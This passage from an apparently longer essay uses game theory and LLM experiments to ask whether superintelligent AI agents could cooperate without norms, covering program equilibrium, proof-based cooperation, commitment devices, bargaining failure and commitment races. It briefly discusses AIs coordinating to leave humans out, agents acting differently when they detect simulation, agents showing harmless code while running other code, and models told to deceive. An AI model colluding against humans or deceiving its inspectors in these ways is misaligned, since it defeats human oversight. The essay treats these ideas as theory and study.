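A language model that keeps a promise or shares a fishery may be repeating what people have written about promises and fisheries. When Ashery and colleagues let Llama 3 agents choose from the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and groups always settled on it. A is a focal point for anyone who learned the alphabet in the usual order, but an agent of alien design would have no reason to favour it. When the researchers instead used pairs of random six-character strings for which the model had no initial preference, the groups still agreed and still favoured one string over the other, so familiar labels don't fully explain the results.

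The dilemmas have the same problem. Economists have written thousands of papers about the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this may be why their models did best at it. Li and Shirado avoided telling models that a game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from their training data how to play repeated games. A model that cites Nash equilibrium when it defects also learned that term from human writing. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback makes models generous, and that reasoning makes them competitive because some of the techniques come from programs built to win at poker. These explanations are speculative, but in both of them the behaviour has human origins.

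Models can also match human results without behaving much like humans. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that Llama 3.3 contributed about as much as people did, but through rewards instead of punishments. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of models playing a repeated dilemma on a network reproduced the overall course of cooperation among people, but not the spread of individual behaviour or the way people adapt to those around them. So even a perfect match in cooperation rates wouldn't show that models follow human norms.

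Agents that were not trained on human text provide cleaner evidence. Shoham and Tennenholtz's simple learners reached conventions without it. But Tewolde and colleagues note that programs that learn separately from their own rewards tend to end up defecting in single-round dilemmas. This fits the theory that separate agents can find a convention by trial and error when they benefit from matching each other's choices, but need something more when each gains by cheating.

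### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms that might help AI models cooperate. The models played single games, repeated games with the same partner, and games with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. In another version, a model could hand its decision to a mediator, a program whose plan everyone knew beforehand. In the last version, models could agree to contracts that moved points between them depending on what they did. The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

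In the asteroid example, the agents might be able to hand their decisions to a mediator. It would cooperate for both agents if both did so, and defect for an agent that did so alone. Handing over the decision would then never leave an agent worse off. A contract might instead require an agent that defects while the other cooperates to pay the other 3. The defector would then get 2 instead of 5 and the cooperator 3 instead of 0, so each agent would do better by cooperating whatever the other did.

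The table gives the average payoff in the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 per cent is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a calculation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 2% |
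| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their records | 32% | Not calculated |
| New partners, with their records and their partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | Nearly 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the single game can support full cooperation, though everyone defecting is still an equilibrium in each. The models fell furthest short of what theory allows when they changed partners. They cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet, which would make a good reputation worse than none. Adding the records of a partner's partners, which should help agents tell cheats from those who punish cheats, slightly reduced cooperation. These models, at least, may therefore be worse at using gossip than at passing it on.

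More capable models didn't always reach the better equilibrium, even when no player could gain by cheating. In a stag hunt, where everyone does best if all players hunt stag, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to hunt stag.

The last column gives some support to the view that selfish agents can cooperate. Selection drove out the more cooperative models in the single game, but favoured cooperation when there was a repeated partner, a mediator or a contract. However, the calculation assumes that users drop models that earn less. The paperclip agent wouldn't replace itself with an agent that earned more, although it might copy that agent's strategy.

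The experiment's software transferred the points promised in contracts and carried out the mediator's plan, so no agent could sign a contract and then withhold the points. In the asteroid case, the pi and paperclip agents would have to build their own enforcement system, and each would have to be sure that the other couldn't tamper with it.

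## Replacing norms with inspection, commitment or merger

A contract needs enforcement because neither party can be sure what the other will do after signing. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) suggest that AIs could instead inspect one another's minds to verify that they are honest. An AI whose mind was hard to read could redesign itself so that others could see it was trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests, or they could fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. A single AI might also dominate all its rivals from the start, though Yudkowsky and Soares think it "a hard call" whether this will happen.

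They aim to show that AIs could keep agreements with one another and still leave humans out, since humans can neither read such minds nor tell whether a proposed successor would cheat them. They don't claim that AIs would have no norms, but the methods they describe make the best case that superintelligent agents could do without norms. If the pi agent could see in the paperclip agent's mind that it would stay on its half of the asteroid, the pi agent wouldn't need courts, reputations or threats.

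### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that cooperation can benefit agents whose dispositions others can recognise. His "straightforward maximiser" always does what best serves its goal given what others do, so it defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises Gauthier as holding that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it benefits an agent among others who share it, and then rational to act on it.

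If the agents can read each other perfectly, the argument is easy. With the asteroid payoffs, constrained maximisers get 3 from one another and 1 from everyone else, while straightforward maximisers get 1 from everybody. Gauthier thought real people were only partly readable, or "translucent", so the result depends on how often they misjudge each other. Three quantities matter:

- *r* is the proportion of agents that are constrained maximisers.
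- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other. If they don't, both defect.
- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited.

A constrained maximiser then earns 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* on average, and a straightforward one earns 1 + 4*rq*. The constrained disposition pays better when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*)

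| Constrained maximisers in the population | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest tolerable *q* if *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 44% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 36% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 1.7% |

Superintelligent agents might read each other much better than people do, but a straightforward maximiser would also be much better at passing for a constrained one, and it gains 4 each time it succeeds. The suggestion that agents could redesign themselves to be readable helps with this problem, because if honest agents can do so easily, an agent that stays hard to read gives the others a reason to distrust it.

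The table treats the make-up of the population as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objected that Gauthier's argument may work only for one agent joining a population of simple rule-followers, not when everyone chooses a disposition strategically. If nearly everyone is a straightforward maximiser, a newcomer gains almost nothing by being constrained, so a population that always defects can stay that way. Even readable agents would still have to move from that equilibrium to the cooperative one.

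Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how anyone comes to have the disposition. This is a serious problem for humans, who can't become trustworthy just by deciding to, but an agent that can rewrite its own code might be able to.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz, one of the two computer scientists who studied social laws for robots, defined a game in which each agent submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither agent would gain by submitting a different one.

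Suppose the pi and paperclip agents both submit this program: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise defect." Both programs cooperate, and each agent gets 3. If the paperclip agent submits anything else, the pi agent's program defects, and the paperclip agent gets at most 1. So neither gains by changing its program, even though they play only once and nobody can punish a defector afterwards.

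This equilibrium is very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the two programs will defect if one contains an extra comment, which has no effect on what a program does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The agents therefore have to settle on the exact text beforehand. Countless other texts would have worked as well, so their choice is a convention in Lewis's sense.

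A program could instead simulate the other program to see what it will do. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 by having each program cooperate outright with some small probability and otherwise copy what the other does in the simulation. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate. An agent that always defected against such a program would earn an average of 1.2, well below the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

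### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Arithmetic is enough because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true things, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

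When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. This result is less obvious because each program's cooperation depends on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version of this case, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove the statement "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove *P* itself. The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself and says "if S has a proof, then *P* is true":

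1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove what S says, and by checking the proof it can also prove that S has one. Putting these together, it can prove *P*.
2. By the starting assumption, if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true.
3. So if S has a proof, *P* is true. That is exactly what S says, and the system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it has now proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, *P* follows.

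Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". Anyone who reads their code can see that if *P* has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so *P* does have a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

The same argument can also lead to defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a reversed version of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default. But the same reasoning applies when *P* is "both programs defect", so two copies with enough time to search for proofs will defect against each other. A designer who relied on intuition could easily choose the wrong program.

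Unlike the program that looks for identical code, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other languages. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and, from slightly stronger axioms, that the other program defects against one that always defects. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left, using the asteroid payoffs.

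| | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical code only** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four opponents, but no program is best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

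Barasz and colleagues studied agents that can search for proofs without limit, which no physical agent can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that consider only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate will cooperate with each other, even if their code is quite different. The limit has to allow for the length of the other program's code.

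A "cooperate unless" program can be exploited if its limit on proof length is too low. If it checks only proofs of up to 10 characters, it can't prove that an always-defecting program will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for that proof. For simplicity, their programs try every possible string of characters, and even a two-symbol alphabet gives about 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters. Real proof-finding software searches more efficiently, and superintelligent agents would surely do better still.

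### The commitment folk theorem

Commitments that depend on what someone else has committed to need not be programs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the couple's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses hire one, they escape the dilemma.

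Kalai and colleagues proved that in any game between two players, suitable commitment devices can support every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the minimum the other could hold it to. Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, this result doesn't require the players to meet again, and each remains free to play without committing.

Some of these payoffs require a lottery. Suppose one agent must give way and neither wants to. Each can submit a 0 or a 1 without seeing the other's choice. If the numbers match, the pi agent gives way, and if they don't, the paperclip agent does. Either agent can guarantee even odds by picking its number at random, whatever the other does, so they don't need a coin they both trust.

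Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces. In their example, a newspaper or some legal body checks that the advertisements lead to definite prices.

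The theorem allows as many possible bargains as repeated dealings did, including very unequal ones. When agents have private information, however, conditional commitments can reach only outcomes in which no agent gains by misrepresenting what it knows, according to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that devices that let agents reveal their information conditionally can sometimes remove the waste this restriction causes.

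### Cooperation from similarity alone

Douglas Hofstadter thought that agents might not need to read each other if each knew that the other reasoned in the same way. Two perfect reasoners facing the same prisoner's dilemma will make the same decision, just as two good students doing the same sum get the same answer. Either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so both should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

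Critics reply that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A would still get more by defecting whatever B does. This follows from causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only the effects of its action. In evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what its action is evidence for, and choosing to cooperate is good evidence that its copy will cooperate.

For agents that aren't exact copies, the evidential calculation depends on how similar they are. Let *b* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A. If B otherwise does the opposite, A expects 3*b* from cooperating and *b* + 5(1 − *b*) from defecting, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If B otherwise always defects, A expects 3*b* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 1/3. Each agent would therefore need to know both how often the other makes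 the same choice and what it does otherwise.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar they were to their partner in a single prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Each model made ten decisions at each score. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often explaining that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a score of 80 but in none at 100.

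Some of the models relied on similarity without good evidence for it. Three cooperated in some trials when the researchers said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. A superintelligent agent would presumably check where the score came from.

Similarity also helps less in larger groups. If each of ten other agents has an independent 90 per cent chance of making the same choice as A, the chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent. Kundu and colleagues found it much harder to get their models to cooperate when more than two played.

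Superrationality has a further difficulty when the agents are of alien design. The pi agent can expect the paperclip agent to reach the same conclusion only if perfect reasoning leads to a single answer, and the two decision theories disagree about whether it does. It may also be unclear what counts as making the same choice. If two agents prefer different radio channels and both reason "use my favourite", they reason the same way but fail to connect because they choose different channels.

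### Language models with readable strategies

Programs used to fail when they tried to interpret arbitrary code. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models have since made such games more practical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

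If Gauthier's constrained maximisers judged every agent with 88 per cent accuracy, two of them would recognise each other about 77 per cent of the time, since both have to be right, and *q* would be 12 per cent. Under his condition, the disposition would then be advantageous once roughly one agent in ten had it. However, nobody wrote these 239 strategies to fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each copy rewrote its program nine times, each time after seeing its opponent's previous version. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round and relied more on past behaviour after that, so the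 models moved from inspection towards ordinary reciprocity.

The researchers also calculated which type of agent would spread if the more successful types multiplied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written as short documents in plain English instead of code. Nine strategies took turns dividing a sum of 60 with one another, and the divider either split the money equally or took it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies' documents and decided which choice the divider's document implied. Payoffs rose more slowly than the money, so taking everything lowered the recipient's payoff by about five times as much as it raised the taker's.

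| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with strategies that would share with this one | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, but not with overly generous ones | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat each strategy as it would treat one that always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Two other models, acting as judges, agreed with at least 96 per cent of these decisions. But the documents did not settle every case. When Mirror meets Mirror, "share if the other would share" is consistent with both of them sharing or both taking, and the original judge chose sharing. Glass notes that a population in which everyone always takes is still an equilibrium.

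Norms persisted in this game too, even though the agents could read each other perfectly. The coalition punishes strategies that share with exploiters, while Chivalry punishes strategies that take from the innocent, so each takes from the other. Which norm prevailed depended on the starting population. When Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starts, about 80 per cent ended with the coalition's norm and no unconditional sharers. In the rest, Chivalry prevailed and the unconditional sharers survived.

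### Whether a mind can be read

FairBot is a few lines long, but a large neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, and a copy of them isn't enough to predict what the network will do in a situation nobody has tried. The pi agent could run a copy of the paperclip agent in simulated situations, but the paperclip agent might behave differently in them if it could tell they weren't real.

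The agents may not have to read everything, though. The paperclip agent could run its drills through a small, simple controller that shuts them off at the boundary. The pi agent would then need to understand only the controller, as long as the paperclip agent had no other drills.

Partial information about another program can also support cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program only probabilities for which program it was facing. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium even with full information.

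A bigger problem is that the code an agent shows may not be the code it runs. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setting, and they answer "no, not yet" when they ask whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate. The paperclip agent could display a harmless program and run another, or hide a second copy of itself far away. To rule this out, the pi agent would have to inspect hardware and perhaps search much of the solar system. Two agents that had observed each other throughout their development might manage this, but two that met as strangers probably couldn't.

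The agents must also agree on what counts as proof, which is easier than it sounds. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots with different axioms, even mutually contradictory ones, can cooperate as long as they all accept the proofs of some shared core system that is strong enough for Löb's argument. Ordinary arithmetic would be enough, and it is hard to imagine a superintelligent agent that rejected it. But an agent that accepted a false axiom might "prove" that a defector would cooperate.

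*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports a finding that simulating each other helps agents when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but can leave them worse off by enabling new threats. If the paperclip agent could simulate the pi agent, it could test many threats in private and make only the one that works. Each agent might also rush to commit itself before the other could read it.

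### What a merger has to settle

A joint successor would replace more norms than inspection would. Once the pi and paperclip agents had handed everything over to a single agent, neither would be left to cheat the other, and the asteroid boundary would have no purpose.

But they would first have to decide what the successor wanted. Suppose a tonne of metal makes one unit of digits or one unit of paperclips, and the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two. It would turn the whole asteroid into processors if digits had 51 per cent of the weight, and into paperclips if they had 49 per cent. Neither agent would want to risk everything on a two-point difference, so they would need a different formula. If the successor maximised the product of the two totals, it would split the metal evenly. They could also write a division of the metal into its goals, and the successor would then be carrying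 out their old property rule.

The two agents would also have to hand over their resources to the successor. If the pi agent gave up its data centres first, the paperclip agent could keep its factories and end up in a stronger position. They could transfer a little at a time, so that neither ever had much to gain by stopping. But each would still have to expect the other to make the next transfer, so until the successor was in charge, they would depend on the kind of rule it was supposed to replace.

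### The norms inside the devices

Inspection and commitment are more convincing as replacements for enforcement than for norms. Two FairBots need no outside enforcement, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. But "cooperate with those who provably cooperate" is still a standard of behaviour that each expects the other to follow, even if neither feels obliged to.

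The devices also depend on arrangements that the formal models assume. In Tennenholtz's game, somebody has to collect the programs, show each program the other and run exactly what the agents submitted. In Kalai and colleagues' model, someone has to check the advertisements. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that people sometimes count the means of making a conditional commitment binding as an institution in its own right. Two superintelligent agents could perhaps build these arrangements into hardware that both had inspected, but more than one design would work, and they would have to agree on which to use.

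A proof of what another agent will do also doesn't determine whether that agent should be spared. FairBot and PrudentBot are equally safe from exploitation, and they differ only in how they treat a program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot cooperates with it, and PrudentBot defects. Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot by comparing such a program to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not making them sicker. But some unconditional cooperators might deserve more consideration than a virus. FairBot would defect even against a person who had never broken a promise, because nobody can prove from the axioms of arithmetic what that person will do.

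## Bargaining that fails between perfect reasoners

Two agents that can prove how each other's programs will behave may still not know what each other wants. Suppose the pi agent owns an asteroid and the paperclip agent wants to buy it with energy, which both can use. If the paperclip agent values the asteroid more, some price would benefit both. But in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, even perfect reasoners will sometimes fail to agree on such a price.

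### The cost of private values

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem has these conditions:

- One seller owns one item, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only the probabilities for the other's value.
- The two values are independent of each other and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so either might be higher.
- Each agent cares about its average gain, and nobody can make it take part if it expects to lose.
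- No outsider subsidises the deal.

Under these conditions, no procedure, whether haggling, an auction or anything else, gets self-interested agents to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Agents could reach any equilibrium outcome of a complicated procedure by reporting their values under rules that make honesty in their interest, so it is enough to study honest reporting.

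In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the agents traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, the average gain would be 1/6. A buyer with value *x* would trade with probability *x*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *x* + *h*, could pretend to have value *x*, trade just as often on the same terms and gain *h* more each time. To be honest, it must therefore expect to gain at least *xh* more than the buyer with value *x* does. These differences add up to *v*²/2 as the value rises from 0 to *v*, so a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The seller needs 1/6 on average for the same reason. Together they need 1/3, twice what trade produces.

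Under the best procedure that meets the conditions, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Their average combined gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. They can achieve this by submitting sealed bids and trading at the midpoint of the two whenever the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 1/12, and the seller asks two thirds of its value plus 1/4. If the asteroid is worth 0.6 to the paperclip agent and 0.5 to the pi agent, the bid is about 0.48 and the asking price about 0.58, so they don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 0.55.

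More intelligence doesn't solve this, because the agents in the proof already reason perfectly. Reasoning well leads them to misstate their true values when they bid. If the seller always asked for its true value, a buyer with value 0.8 would gain 0.16 on average by bidding 0.8, but 0.21 by bidding 0.53.

If better predictions let each agent narrow the other's value down to the same range, a tenth as wide as before, the average loss would also be a tenth as large, but it would still be 16 per cent of what trade could have yielded. The loss would disappear if the pi agent could work out the paperclip agent's exact value, but the paperclip agent would be using its own intelligence to prevent that.

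Agents with many items to trade can do better by adopting a rule that limits how often each may claim a high value. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that if each party may do so only as often as high values are expected to occur, the loss per item shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. A pi agent that claimed a high value for every asteroid would soon use up its allowance.

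### Why rational states fight

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that because wars are costly, both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely result without fighting. Even if no world government stops them and each expects to gain from war, that doesn't explain why they fail to find such a deal.

Suppose the pi and paperclip agents both claim an asteroid worth 100 to each. The pi agent would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The pi agent can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and the paperclip agent 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the pi agent between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

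Fearon thought that only two mechanisms could convincingly explain why rational states miss such deals. One is private information about strength or resolve, together with an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose the pi agent would beat a weak paperclip agent 80 per cent of the time and a strong one 40 per cent of the time, but doesn't know which it faces. A weak paperclip agent expects 10 from war and a strong one 50. The table shows what the pi agent gets from two possible final offers.

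| Share offered to the paperclip agent | If it is weak | If it is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | It accepts, and the pi agent gets 50 | It accepts, and the pi agent gets 50 |
| 10 | It accepts, and the pi agent gets 90 | It fights, and the pi agent gets 30 on average |

If the pi agent thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the paperclip agent is weak, it does better to offer 10 and risk a war. A strong paperclip agent can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

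The other mechanism is that one side can't commit to keeping the deal. Suppose an asteroid field yields 100 in each of two decades, and a war would lose each side 10 and settle who gets the yield from then on. The paperclip agent has an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only a 20 per cent chance in the second decade, because the pi agent is growing. If it fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, it can get at most 30 in the second decade, because the pi agent could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting then. Even if it took the whole 100 in the first decade, its total would be at most 130. So it attacks now unless the pi agent can commit to giving it a larger share in the second decade.

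Fearon also considered whether bargaining fails over indivisible goods, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing because states can make side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If the first asteroid couldn't be split, the agents could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance for the pi agent, and avoid the damage a war would do. But if the paperclip agent lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 30 from fighting, so it would have reason to break the agreement.

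### Which causes of war would survive

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni (2022) ask when artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would fail to avoid conflict. They answer that either no outcome exists that all the AGIs would prefer to the conflict, or the AGIs are capable enough to fight but not to avoid fighting. An agent that wanted data centres to burn for the sake of burning might fit the first case. The pi and paperclip agents don't, since fighting uses up metal and energy that both want.

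For superintelligent agents, the question is which capabilities would arrive first. Agents that could bind themselves to accept the result of a random draw would have little trouble with indivisible goods. An agent's growing power is harder to deal with. The pi agent might build a machine to hand over part of the yield in the second decade, but the machine would have to withstand an agent much more capable than the one that built it. A promise that must last through several rounds of self-improvement is therefore harder to secure than one about next week.

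Private information could also persist even if no agent lies. An agent that wants peace and can prove its strength may still have a good reason not to prove it.

### Disclosure on conditions

Agents that can prove something about themselves often end up doing so. Strong agents prove that they are strong, so others infer that an agent that stays silent is weak, and even moderately weak agents would rather prove how strong they are than be taken for weaker. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where this reasoning fails, adapted from work by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar on war between two countries. The case applies equally well to the pi and paperclip agents.

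Suppose the paperclip agent's defences have a gap in one of two places. The pi agent would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the gap, so it won't attack while both places seem equally likely. An inspection that revealed the paperclip agent's strength would also reveal the gap, so the paperclip agent refuses inspection even if it is strong. If the pi agent thinks the paperclip agent is unlikely enough to be strong, they go to war.

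DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a device that discloses an agent's information only to agents whose own devices will disclose in return and then carry out the agreed deal. The paperclip agent could then reveal its strength and its gap, knowing that the pi agent had bound itself not to attack the gap. If the pi agent's device won't do the same, the paperclip agent discloses nothing and does whatever hurts the pi agent most.

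They proved that agents with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least the minimum payoff the others could hold it to while keeping their own information secret. This includes every efficient outcome that meets that minimum. Conditional commitments alone can't do this, because agents still need an incentive to be honest. Disclosure removes that need, because the device reveals the true value. If the asteroid is worth 0.6 to one agent and 0.5 to the other, they can trade at 0.55.

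The devices in the proof recognise only one another, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that cooperates with any program that discloses and cooperates. Like Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If ε is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

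The remedy has demanding requirements:

- Each agent must show that the code it has shared really controls what it does.
- Sharing the code must not give away the secret. An agent could keep its strategy and its private information in separate modules. Or both agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.
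- The agents need a source of randomness that they both trust.
- They must already have settled on which deal their devices will carry out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that the box needs no arbitrator, since the agents make all the strategic decisions. The agents would still have to trust whoever built it. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard that no present institution or AI system meets, and warn that AI systems trained separately by different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments. They also cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained to negotiate by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model that imitated humans did. The system was tiny by current standards, but the result fits the theory that more skilled bargainers can reach agreement less often.

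### Racing to commit

The ability to make commitments can also cause conflict. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. When two of these agents play, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to, and preferably before the other has finished thinking.

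An agent can move "first", in his sense, without acting earlier in time. If the pi agent predicts the paperclip agent's commitment and adapts to it, the paperclip agent has in effect moved first, even if it won't exist for another year. An agent can therefore lose by finding out too much about what the other will do.

If each agent commits without knowing of the other's commitment, the result can be disastrous. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

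These standards can recommend very different divisions. Suppose the agents are dividing 100 tonnes of metal, and the paperclip agent's factories can use at most 50 tonnes. The Nash solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the pi agent about 67 and the paperclip agent 33, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If each agent has committed to punishing anyone who demands more than its own favoured solution allows, each will consider the other's demand excessive, and they will fight.

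Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not avoid this problem. He says they would all benefit from learning more before they committed, but each benefits individually from committing sooner, so they may do it before they are wise enough to choose well. He points out that a human can't commit to lifelong revenge on a whim, while an AGI might only have to change its code. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

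A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligence could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from becoming a disaster.

Two agents can still clash if they refuse to look at each other. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

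### Making conflict cheaper

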